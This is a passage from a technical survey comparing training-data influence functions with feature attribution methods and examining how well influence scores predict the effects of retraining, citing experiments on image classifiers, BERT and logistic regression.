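### A fish and four children

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that distinguish dogs from fish, both trained on 900 photographs of each animal. One was Inception v3, a neural network for recognising photographs, in which they trained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which compares images by the distance between their pixel values. They then computed the influence of the training images on each model's prediction for a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly.

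For the support vector machine, influence declined with pixel distance until it was almost zero, and among nearby images, fish mostly helped and dogs mostly harmed. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception, and the two most helpful images suggested that it had learned the distinctive features of clownfish. Some of the most helpful images were of dogs. In a linear last layer, training on a dog moves the weights away from that dog's representation. This helps the model recognise a fish if the two representations point in opposite directions after the inverse Hessian has adjusted for the other data.

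This example is a single photograph, and Koh and Liang did not compute feature scores for it. The two classifiers are different functions, so pixel maps might also have distinguished them. But a pixel map of the fish could not have shown that training photographs of dogs helped the network recognise it.

Koh and Liang's other case is a logistic regression that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It uses 127 features and was trained on about 20,000 patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, leaving three who had and one who had not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

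The model's coefficients did not show why it misclassified some children. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger ones. Influence scores were then computed for a misclassified child picked at random. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The three who had returned to hospital harmed the prediction, and the one who had not returned helped it.

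The comparison is somewhat unfair to feature attribution, because a coefficient is not a feature score for a particular patient. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models multiplies the coefficient by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Almost no one in the data is a child, so a child's score would be nearly the full coefficient. Some of the 14 features with larger coefficients might have scored lower because the child's values for them were close to average. Feature attribution might therefore have drawn attention to the child's age, but it could not have shown that the model had learned about children from only four patients, a fact that explains the error and suggests how to fix it.

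### When the two kinds of score disagree

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov made a more direct comparison in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) by computing both kinds of score for the same predictions. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on two tasks with 10,000 examples each. One was sentiment analysis, judging whether a text such as a film review is positive or negative. The other was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The feature score for each word in a query was the dot product of the word's vector with the gradient of the output.

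In sentiment analysis, the two kinds of score were consistent. Influential training examples tended to contain the word that most supported the prediction. When Han and colleagues removed this word from the query, an average of 65% of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten, compared with 84% when they removed a word with a middling score.

For inference, by contrast, removing the most supportive word left 46% of the top ten, but removing the word that counted most against the prediction left only 33%. This is surprising, since removing evidence against a prediction should not change the prediction.

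For one inference query, the model correctly answered that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." The most influential training examples had nothing to do with managers or secretaries, but in each, the two sentences shared many words. This suggested that the model was relying on shared words and had not necessarily understood the passive voice. Scores for individual words could hardly have shown this, because the overlap is a relation between the sentences.

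Han and colleagues then tested the idea on 30 artificial sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. They fitted a curve to the relation between influence and word overlap. The curvature is greater when training examples with high overlap are concentrated among those that most support or most oppose the prediction. It averaged about 0.0033 for the artificial pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary ones. For pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first, adding "not" to the second sentence reduced the average from 0.0031 to 0.0005. The model therefore appears to rely on overlap much less when the sentences are ordinary or contain a negation.

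Han and colleagues conclude that influence functions may suit natural language inference better, while word scores may be enough for sentiment. The disagreement between the two sets of scores is not enough to establish this, because either set could be wrong. A retraining test gives the influence scores some independent support. Removing the tenth of the training data that most supported an inference prediction lowered the retrained model's confidence by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random tenth made almost no difference. They did not test the word scores in a similar way or ask users which explanation was more helpful.

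The example also shows a weakness of influence scores. The scores identified the training pairs, but people had to notice what those pairs had in common. Han and colleagues warn that a pattern in the influential examples is not enough evidence that the model used it.

### Scoring the features of training examples

An influence score is one number for a whole training example. If a training photograph of a sheep is influential, the reason could be the animal, the grass or a watermark in the corner, and the score does not show which. Feature attribution gives each part its own score, but only for parts of the query.

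Koh and Liang derived a way of combining the two. Changing a training example from z to z′ amounts to removing z and adding z′, so the query's loss changes by approximately the influence score of z minus that of z′. For a small change, all that matters is how quickly the score changes with each feature of z. The effect on the query's loss, per unit of each feature, is

−(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂),

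where ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂) contains the rates at which the training example's gradient changes with its features.

In data set A, removing (1, 2) has no effect on the slope, but moving it to (1.1, 2) lowers the slope by 0.042. The same calculation gives an estimate of 0.040. Changing an example's features can therefore change the model even when the example has an influence score of zero.

In the hospital model, this measure showed that the feature for being a child accounted for much of the four children's influence. Koh and Liang also used it to attack the dog and fish classifier. They altered a training photograph, by amounts too small to see, in the direction that would most increase the loss on a chosen test photograph, then retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. For 335 of the 591 test photographs that the classifier originally got right, altering a single training photograph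 was enough to reverse the prediction. This is good evidence that the measure finds pixels that matter, at least when only the last layer is trained.

*Training feature attribution* is a more general name for scoring the parts of training examples. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) introduced the method for text, and Bacha and George extended it to photographs in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025). They write that Koh and Liang used pixel influence for attacks without recognising its value for explanation, but the hospital case is an earlier example of using the same idea to explain an error.

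One method applies feature attribution to any score that links a training example to a query, instead of to the model's output. The score chosen was one Hanawa and colleagues had recommended, the cosine between the loss gradients for the training example and the query. The derivative of this cosine with respect to each pixel of the training photograph gives a map of the pixels that matter for the query. To reduce noise, the method averages the maps over 50 slightly altered copies.

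The maps depend on the query. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the query showed a person, and the dog when the query showed a dog. In another case, a network misclassified a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training photographs showed a dalmatian that looked like the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep, and the map highlighted the dog.

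SimplEx can also use Integrated Jacobians to score the features of other examples, but these scores relate to the latent representation, not the effect of training.

Bacha and George also trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep as cows when the square was missing. For one such error, they compared their method with Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method that highlights the regions of an image that matter most to a network's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, while their method's map of the most influential training photograph highlighted the red square.

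Bacha and George argue that feature attribution cannot detect this problem because the query has no red square in it. This is true of Grad-CAM, but other methods compare the query with a reference image. If the reference had a red square in the corner, Integrated Gradients could give that corner of the query a negative score for "sheep". However, someone would have to suspect the square before choosing that reference, whereas a person can see it in the training photographs without knowing what to look for.

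Bacha and George also tested the maps quantitatively on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on 90% of the training photographs. For each of 50 test photographs, they took the 20 most helpful photographs from the remaining 10%. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each, replaced the others with the data set's average, and trained the network on the result for a single step. Then they measured the change in loss on the test photograph and compared it with the change after keeping random pixels.

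| Pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels lowered the loss more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60%. This supports the maps, but the paper's introduction overstates the test by describing it as "masking training images and retraining". The test used only one additional training step, and the gradient cosine is designed to predict the effect of exactly such a step. The photographs were also new to the network, so the test concerns what the network would learn from them, not what it had already learned. The results were also uneven. Keeping 10% of the pixels lowered the loss more than keeping 50%, perhaps because the masking itself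 makes the photographs unnatural.

### Is feature attribution less reliable?

People who favour explanations by example often point out that feature attributions can be misleading. Much of the evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They argued that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network's parameters are randomized. The explanation should also change if the network was trained on randomly shuffled labels, since such a network cannot have learned what the objects look like.

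Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, producing almost the same maps for trained and random networks. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it computes gradients backwards through the network. The failed methods' maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, but a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without using a network.

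Whether Integrated Gradients passed depends on whether the comparison ignores the signs of its scores. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised much of the network. This is partly because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which keeps the object's shape visible whatever the gradients are. With signs included, however, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomised parameters.

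In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the choice of tasks. If an image contains only one digit, a correct map for a trained network will highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too, so the two maps can be similar even if the method works perfectly. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on one of two objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a good method must depend on the model but doubt that this test can tell good methods from bad ones.

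A method can also pass the test by being noisy. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result on a common version of the test, because two random maps do not resemble each other. They also found that randomising a network's upper layers leaves much of its behaviour intact, so an accurate map should not change completely. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients, reversing the original test's ranking.

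The randomisation test is still a useful warning against judging maps by their looks. But it isn't a reason to prefer example-based methods, because some of the similarity measures Hanawa and colleagues tested failed it too.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a more fundamental criticism. It considers the use of feature scores to predict how the output would respond to a change in the input, such as whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of a loan. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, and if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

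A feature's score may not show whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two models each have one feature, x, with a reference point of x = 0 and a query of x = 1. The first computes f(x) = x. The second computes 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at the reference point and 1 at the query, so x must have a score of 1 in both. But increasing x slightly from the query raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

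The theorem generalises this example. If the possible models are flexible enough, no rule for inferring local behaviour from such scores can do better than guessing in the worst case. When a rule has to decide between two opposing hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", its guaranteed rates of correct answers under each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

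The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. The accuracy of SHAP and Integrated Gradients was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which usually has little effect on the output.

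The result does not apply to linear models, and gradients show how the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again, which is reliable but can take many runs. For ten features, and provided the output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect whether a 5% change has an effect of more than 1%, with a success rate above 90% and no false alarms.

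Some accounts of the theorem are inaccurate. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but the theorem is about methods that do satisfy its two requirements. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a linear explanation cannot capture a highly non-linear model, but the second model in the example above has only one bend, and the counterexamples in the proof are also simple. The paper also argues that ordinary feature scores fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead.

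Another response is to drop some of the requirements. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual ones are too restrictive. They prove that, for smooth models, any method that meets three common requirements must give scores close to the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, unless the model curves a lot. They keep only the requirement that the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the models' scores, and build new methods from there.

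Correlated features can also make feature rankings unstable. If floor area and number of rooms rise together, two house-price models can predict equally well while one relies mostly on area and the other mostly on rooms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking that is faithful to each model will therefore sometimes change when someone retrains the model on the same data. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about houses from the ranking, even if it is correct for one model.

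None of these results shows that example scores are more reliable than feature scores. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about using a score to draw conclusions about something it does not measure, and people make the same mistake with influence scores if they take a score of zero to mean that an example's label does not matter.

A fairer comparison gives both kinds of explanation the same task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether feature attributions and rankings of training examples could alert a person to a misleading signal that a model had learned from its training data, if the person did not already know about the signal. As the title suggests, the results give little reason to rely on either for this.

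## Do influence scores predict what retraining would do?

An influence score predicts the result of leave-one-out retraining, so researchers can check it by retraining. They usually choose one query, retrain the model without each of several training examples in turn, and compare the changes in the query's loss with the scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values fit a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how well the two rankings agree. Multiplying every score by ten would change neither correlation, so neither tests the absolute size of the scores.

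### Early success on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang first ran this check on a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and removed each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn, retraining each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. This is expected in theory, because the loss penalised large weights and so had a single minimum.

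"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits for 500,000 steps. Training had not converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the paper used a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was still 0.86.

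That is a good result, but the test was favourable. The network had fewer than half as many parameters as training images, while many networks have far more parameters than images. The test also left out all the images with low scores. After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, 6% of the original training, instead of retraining from scratch. This warm start keeps the network near the minimum that the influence function describes, whereas starting from random parameters may not.

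### Larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends. They began by training a network with one hidden layer of five units on the Iris data, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The network was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly, which rules out errors from methods such as LiSSA. They examined influence on the test flower with the highest loss, checking the top sixth of the training flowers.

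Basu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between influence scores and the effects of retraining when they used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51, and they had to add damping to make the Hessian invertible. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell considerably when the network had eight layers. The largest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which they suspect makes the first-order estimate worse.

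On digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, they tested larger networks with two queries each, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each query they removed the 40 most influential training images one by one and, like Koh and Liang, continued from the trained parameters for 6% of the original steps. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
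|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one query and 40 removals. Two unrelated lists of 40 numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so the small differences in the table mean little. The drop from 0.87 to 0.22 is too large to dismiss as chance.

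Weight decay did not always help. For the highest-loss query on CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without it, and the correlation for ResNet-18 rose from 0.42 to 0.69. The correlation also varied by query, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images even for the small convolutional network. Influence scores agreed with retraining much less for low-scoring training images than for the highest-scoring ones, so the top few images in a ranking are more reliable than the ranking as a whole.

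Basu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. The correlations for two queries were below 0.15. But when they trained the network for two more passes without removing any photographs, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Leaving out one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that large. The loss changes they used as the standard evidently came mostly from the extra training, so the low correlations are weak evidence against influence functions.

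### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. But they computed the scores for the last layer only and retrained only that layer. This makes the problem close to logistic regression regardless of how many layers come before it, so the lack of a significant depth effect is not surprising.

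Their larger networks did poorly too. In ten repetitions on digits and CIFAR-10, only a small network on digits reached a significant correlation. Epifano and colleagues blame the way researchers test the scores. In their examples, an Iris network and a digit network both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates were close to the true changes on Iris and far from them on digits. During retraining, the query's loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on digits, which suggests that the digit network was leaving the minimum it had started from.

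They conclude that there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. This follows if the tests are as flawed as they say, but the same flaws would undermine any evidence that the explanations are accurate.

Other work also casts doubt on depth and width as the causes. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of disagreement, and found that the first-order approximation improves as a network gets wider. In a 2022 analysis of two-layer networks, Zhang and Zhang likewise found that influence functions do better in wider networks, according to *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). The benefit of weight decay has held up better, as Bae and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced every source of disagreement they measured.

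### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues turned from whether the scores disagree with retraining to why. They start with retraining from scratch and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence score:

1. **Warm start.** Training begins at the trained parameters instead of the original random ones.
2. **Proximity.** Damping adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
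3. **Non-convergence.** The calculation treats the trained parameters as a minimum, even if training stopped early.
4. **Linearisation.** A first-order estimate replaces the actual minimum of the new objective.
5. **Solver.** LiSSA or conjugate gradients find the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

A model with two parameters shows the effect of a warm start, in which retraining begins from the trained parameters. Suppose the model predicts y = ax + bz, and the training data are (x, z) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with the outcome 1. The best parameters are a = 1 and b = 1. Removing the second example leaves nothing in the data to determine b. Gradient descent from a warm start keeps b at 1, so the prediction for (0, 1) stays at 1. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 never moves b, so the prediction is 0. The removed example has an influence score of zero because the model fitted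 it exactly. That score correctly predicts no change after a warm start, but not the drop from 1 to 0 after training from scratch.

Bae and colleagues reserve the word "error" for linearisation and the solver. They call the differences from warm start, proximity and non-convergence "gaps", because each of them replaces the original question about the training data with a slightly different one. Putting these three changes together gives what they call the proximal Bregman response function. It returns the parameters θ that minimise

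(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ̂, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where f(θ, x) is the network's output for x, θ̂ stands for the trained parameters, whether or not they are a minimum, and z is the example to remove. The sum keeps the predictions on the training data close to the present ones. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which counteracts what the model learned from it. The last term is the damping penalty.

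D is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at a new output y lies above the tangent drawn at the old output ŷ:

D(y, ŷ) = L(y) − L(ŷ) − L′(ŷ)(y − ŷ).

For half the squared error, this is ½(y − ŷ)², which replaces the recorded outcome with the network's own prediction as the target. The trained parameters therefore minimize this objective before z is removed, wherever training stopped.

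If training the line on the earlier points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) stops at a slope of 1.5, short of the best slope of 1.643, continuing without (3, 6) lowers the slope to 1. This change of −0.5 includes the effect of training for longer. The new objective instead uses the line's current predictions, (1, 1.5), (2, 3) and (3, 4.5), as targets and subtracts the loss on (3, 6). Without damping, its minimum is at a slope of 0.6, a change of −0.9. No ordinary training run on the two remaining points would end at a slope that low, because a slope of 1 fits them exactly.

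### How closely the scores match the new target

Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples from each model, one at a time. For logistic regression, all five sources of disagreement were small. For the neural networks, which included image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model, the three gaps outweighed the linearisation and solver errors. Non-convergence contributed the most in the language model, which they trained for only ten passes through the data to avoid overfitting.

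They also correlated the influence estimates with the changes in test loss on digits. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Warm-start retraining | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
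| Proximal Bregman response function | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

A few extreme values probably produced the figure of −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers, because the corresponding rank correlation is 0.01. The negative figure therefore does not mean that the scores are systematically reversed. The first row shows that the scores carried almost no information about retraining from scratch. The last row is much better, although for LeNet the difference between 0.93 and 0.52 suggests that the scores got the large effects right but often got the order of the smaller ones wrong.

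Warm-start retraining also did much worse in Bae and colleagues' test than in Koh and Liang's, where the correlation was 0.86. One likely reason is that Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which matter very little. Another is that they continued training for 50% of the original number of passes, compared with 6% of the original steps in the earlier tests.

### Does a different question rescue the explanation?

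Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question" and are not necessarily fragile. The evidence for their accuracy is strong. But high correlations with the new target don't show whether the new question is worth answering, because that target differs from the influence estimate only by the linearisation and solver errors. Wei and colleagues object that the target's unusual objective was tailored to be closer to influence functions.

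The target also depends on the damping, λ. For the fully trained three-point line, the proximal Bregman response to removing (3, 6) is a change in slope of −0.643 when λ is 0, the same as for retraining, but −0.402 when λ is 1. The estimate shrinks too, from −0.230 to −0.189, so a user who picks a larger λ changes both the estimate and the target it is judged against. With a very large λ, the parameters would hardly move and the linear approximation would become nearly exact. Agreement would then be close to perfect even though the effect would be tiny, so good agreement cannot show which λ is right. Bae and colleagues did not inflate their agreement this way, since they used a small λ of 0.001, and they note that more damping reduces the errors but widens the proximity gap.

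For some purposes, influence scores don't need to predict what retraining would do. Someone looking for wrongly labelled examples needs a list of candidates and can check each one directly. A developer can also use the scores to find which examples the current model is most sensitive to, or to choose examples for a short round of corrective training.

Influence scores do not support claims about what would have happened without an example. A patient may ask whether a hospital's model would have made the same prediction without their record in the training data. A developer may want to know whether deleting a suspicious example and retraining will remove an error. Both questions are about retraining, and the scores in the table above did not predict its results for any of the five networks. An influence score alone is therefore not enough to tell the patient or developer that an example "caused"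 a prediction.

Retraining from scratch is also an imperfect standard because its result varies between runs, which makes the true effect of one example harder to measure. An influence score is still not a measurement of that effect. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists flat or negative curvature and incomplete training among the theoretical reasons why influence functions may not work well for language models.

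### How long a forecast lasts

A narrower claim is that an influence score predicts what happens if training continues for a short time. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines how short that time is. It compares two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order, but one gives some examples slightly more or less weight. The paper proves an upper limit on the distance between their parameters, and this limit grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes.

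An upper limit can be far above the true value, so they also measured the distance for BERT on film-review sentiment and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, giving 16 training examples extra weight. The distance did grow exponentially. A first-order estimate assumes that the parameters change in proportion to the change in weight, so it must eventually fail.

A second experiment reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples and tracked the losses on 16 test examples. For BERT, influence scores correlated strongly with the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and also declined. Random variation cannot explain the decline because both runs used the same batches and random numbers.

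The analysis also shows that TracIn, which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, doesn't account for how changing one training step affects all the later steps. Those steps start from different parameters, so they change too.

Schioppa and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores for short interventions. To correct a wrong prediction, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabelled them with the query's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. On film reviews, this worked far more often than relabelling random examples with the wrongly predicted label, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. Most of the relabelled examples had been correctly labelled, so the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to them but doesn't show that they caused the error.

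### When only the final model is available

People who download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face often have no saved checkpoints and cannot repeat the training, even if they have the training data. Wei and colleagues argue that these users cannot find out what an example contributed during training, but can still measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their standard for this sensitivity comes from training the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example, and taking the difference in the query's loss between the two resulting models. They average this difference over many random orderings of the data.

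Subtracting the run on all the data removes the effect of training for longer. For the line that stopped at a slope of 1.5, further training to convergence gives a slope of 1.643 with (3, 6) and 1 without it, so removing the point changes the slope by −0.643. Retraining from scratch gives the same change because this model's loss has only one minimum. For a neural network, further training and retraining can give different results, and the result of further training also depends on how long it lasts.

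Wei and colleagues show mathematically that several methods approximate this standard. The simplest is the dot product of the two loss gradients at the final parameters, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint. Influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss. Wei and colleagues tested eight methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with 50 or 100 training examples each and 100 random orderings. For each query, they computed the cosine similarity between each method's scores and those from further training.

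The gradient dot product was among the most accurate methods at the start, but its accuracy declined with further training. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or conjugate gradients stayed accurate for longer, and sometimes became more accurate, but they never matched the dot product at its best (Wei et al., 2025, NeurIPS slides).

A calculation shows why the gradient dot product becomes less accurate as training continues. Suppose again that the query's gradient is (1, 1), two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss has curvatures of 10 and 0.1 along the two axes. If the step sizes of further training add up to 0.01, removing the first example changes the query's loss 1.9 times as much as removing the second, close to the factor of 2 that the dot products predict. If the step sizes add up to 100, removing the second example changes the loss 50 times as much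 as removing the first, which is what influence functions predict. The effect of removing an example soon levels off along the steep axis but keeps growing for much longer along the flat one. This calculation assumes constant curvature, but in a real network the curvature changes as the parameters move, which may be why influence functions didn't become accurate later in training.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to influence functions. Wei and colleagues used a damping of 0.01 and saw the similarity rise as they increased it, so more tuning might have improved the results. Since heavy damping turns an influence score into a multiple of the gradient dot product, part of that rise may come from discarding the curvature. Scores from DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, already had a cosine similarity typically above 0.95 with the plain dot product, even though DataInf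 is designed to account for curvature. TRAK did badly, but it normally averages over several networks, and Wei and colleagues could use only one.

All the methods were much less accurate on photographs and film reviews than on tabular data. For the film reviews, nearly all of the 50 training examples had almost no effect, and only one or two at either end of the ranking stood out. Measuring this took about 1,000 GPU-hours for a version of BERT that is tiny by current standards.

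## What happens when many examples are removed, or training is repeated?

Leave-one-out retraining gives different results from run to run, which makes it a less clear standard than it sounds. A network usually starts with random parameters and is trained on its examples in random order. Both depend on the seed, a number that initializes the random number generator. Two networks trained with different seeds will give slightly different outputs for almost every query, even when their training data is identical.

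Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one example raises it by 0.001 on average. If a researcher trains m networks with the example and m without it, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05²/m). Reducing this error to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, takes 20,000 networks of each kind. Measuring an effect half as large with the same relative precision would take four times as many.

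### Attribution when training is random

*Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks. The task is then to predict how removing an example changes this distribution, rather than what a single retrained network will do.

On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the idea by removing single examples from the training data of a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between the predicted outputs and those of individual retrained networks was close to zero, but it approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

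Some of the poor results for influence functions may therefore be due to noise. But the predictions in this experiment came from unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step and takes more computation than influence functions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the results of unrolled differentiation approach those of influence functions as training goes on, except in directions where the loss is flat. On the concrete data, the two methods' predictions eventually had a correlation of about 0.9. It is less certain whether the methods also agree for large networks.

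Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose the loss on a query is 0.5 in every run, but without a certain example it is 0.4 in half of the runs and 0.6 in the other half. The average effect of removing the example is zero, even though the example makes the result repeatable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted curves to artificial data. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more.

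They also ranked random subsets of the concrete and handwritten-digit data twice, by their effect on the output's average and by their effect on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their subsets for concrete and 11% for digits, about what would be expected by chance.

### Adding up the scores of a group

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so it takes fewer training runs to measure. People also often want to know the effect of a whole group, such as all the records from one hospital. Most attribution methods estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) describes how Koh, Ang and colleagues did this with influence functions in 2019. Possible uses of group estimates include dividing credit among data sources and studying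 the effects of demographic groups.

Adding up the influence estimates for individual examples can underestimate the effect of removing them together. For example, a line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) has a slope of 1.643. The influence estimates for removing (1, 1) and (2, 2) are 0.046 and 0.184, which add up to 0.230. Removing both points raises the slope to 2, a change of 0.357. The true effects of removing each point alone, 0.049 and 0.257, also add up to less than this, at 0.307. Once one of the points is gone, the other has more influence on the slope because there is less data.

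When examples are redundant, the sum of their individual effects can miss the group's effect entirely, because each example can score zero even if the prediction depends entirely on the group. The sum can also be too large. If a model learns a rule only when it has seen both of two examples, removing either one prevents it from learning the rule, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

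A second-order correction accounts for some of this interaction. In the three-point example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) contribute 5/14 of the Hessian, so the correction multiplies the sum of the estimates by 1 + 5/14, raising it from 0.230 to 0.312. Dividing the sum by 1 − 5/14 instead gives the true change of 0.357. The correction that Basu, You and Feizi derived also works for other losses and spreads the removed weight over the remaining examples. Its size is of the order of (k/n)² when k of n examples are removed, so it hardly matters for a single example but can matter for a large group.

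In a logistic regression for handwritten digits with half the training data removed, a corrected sum of the individual examples' influences had an over 55% higher correlation with the results of retraining than the plain sum. Neither sum gave good estimates in deep networks.

### The linear datamodeling score

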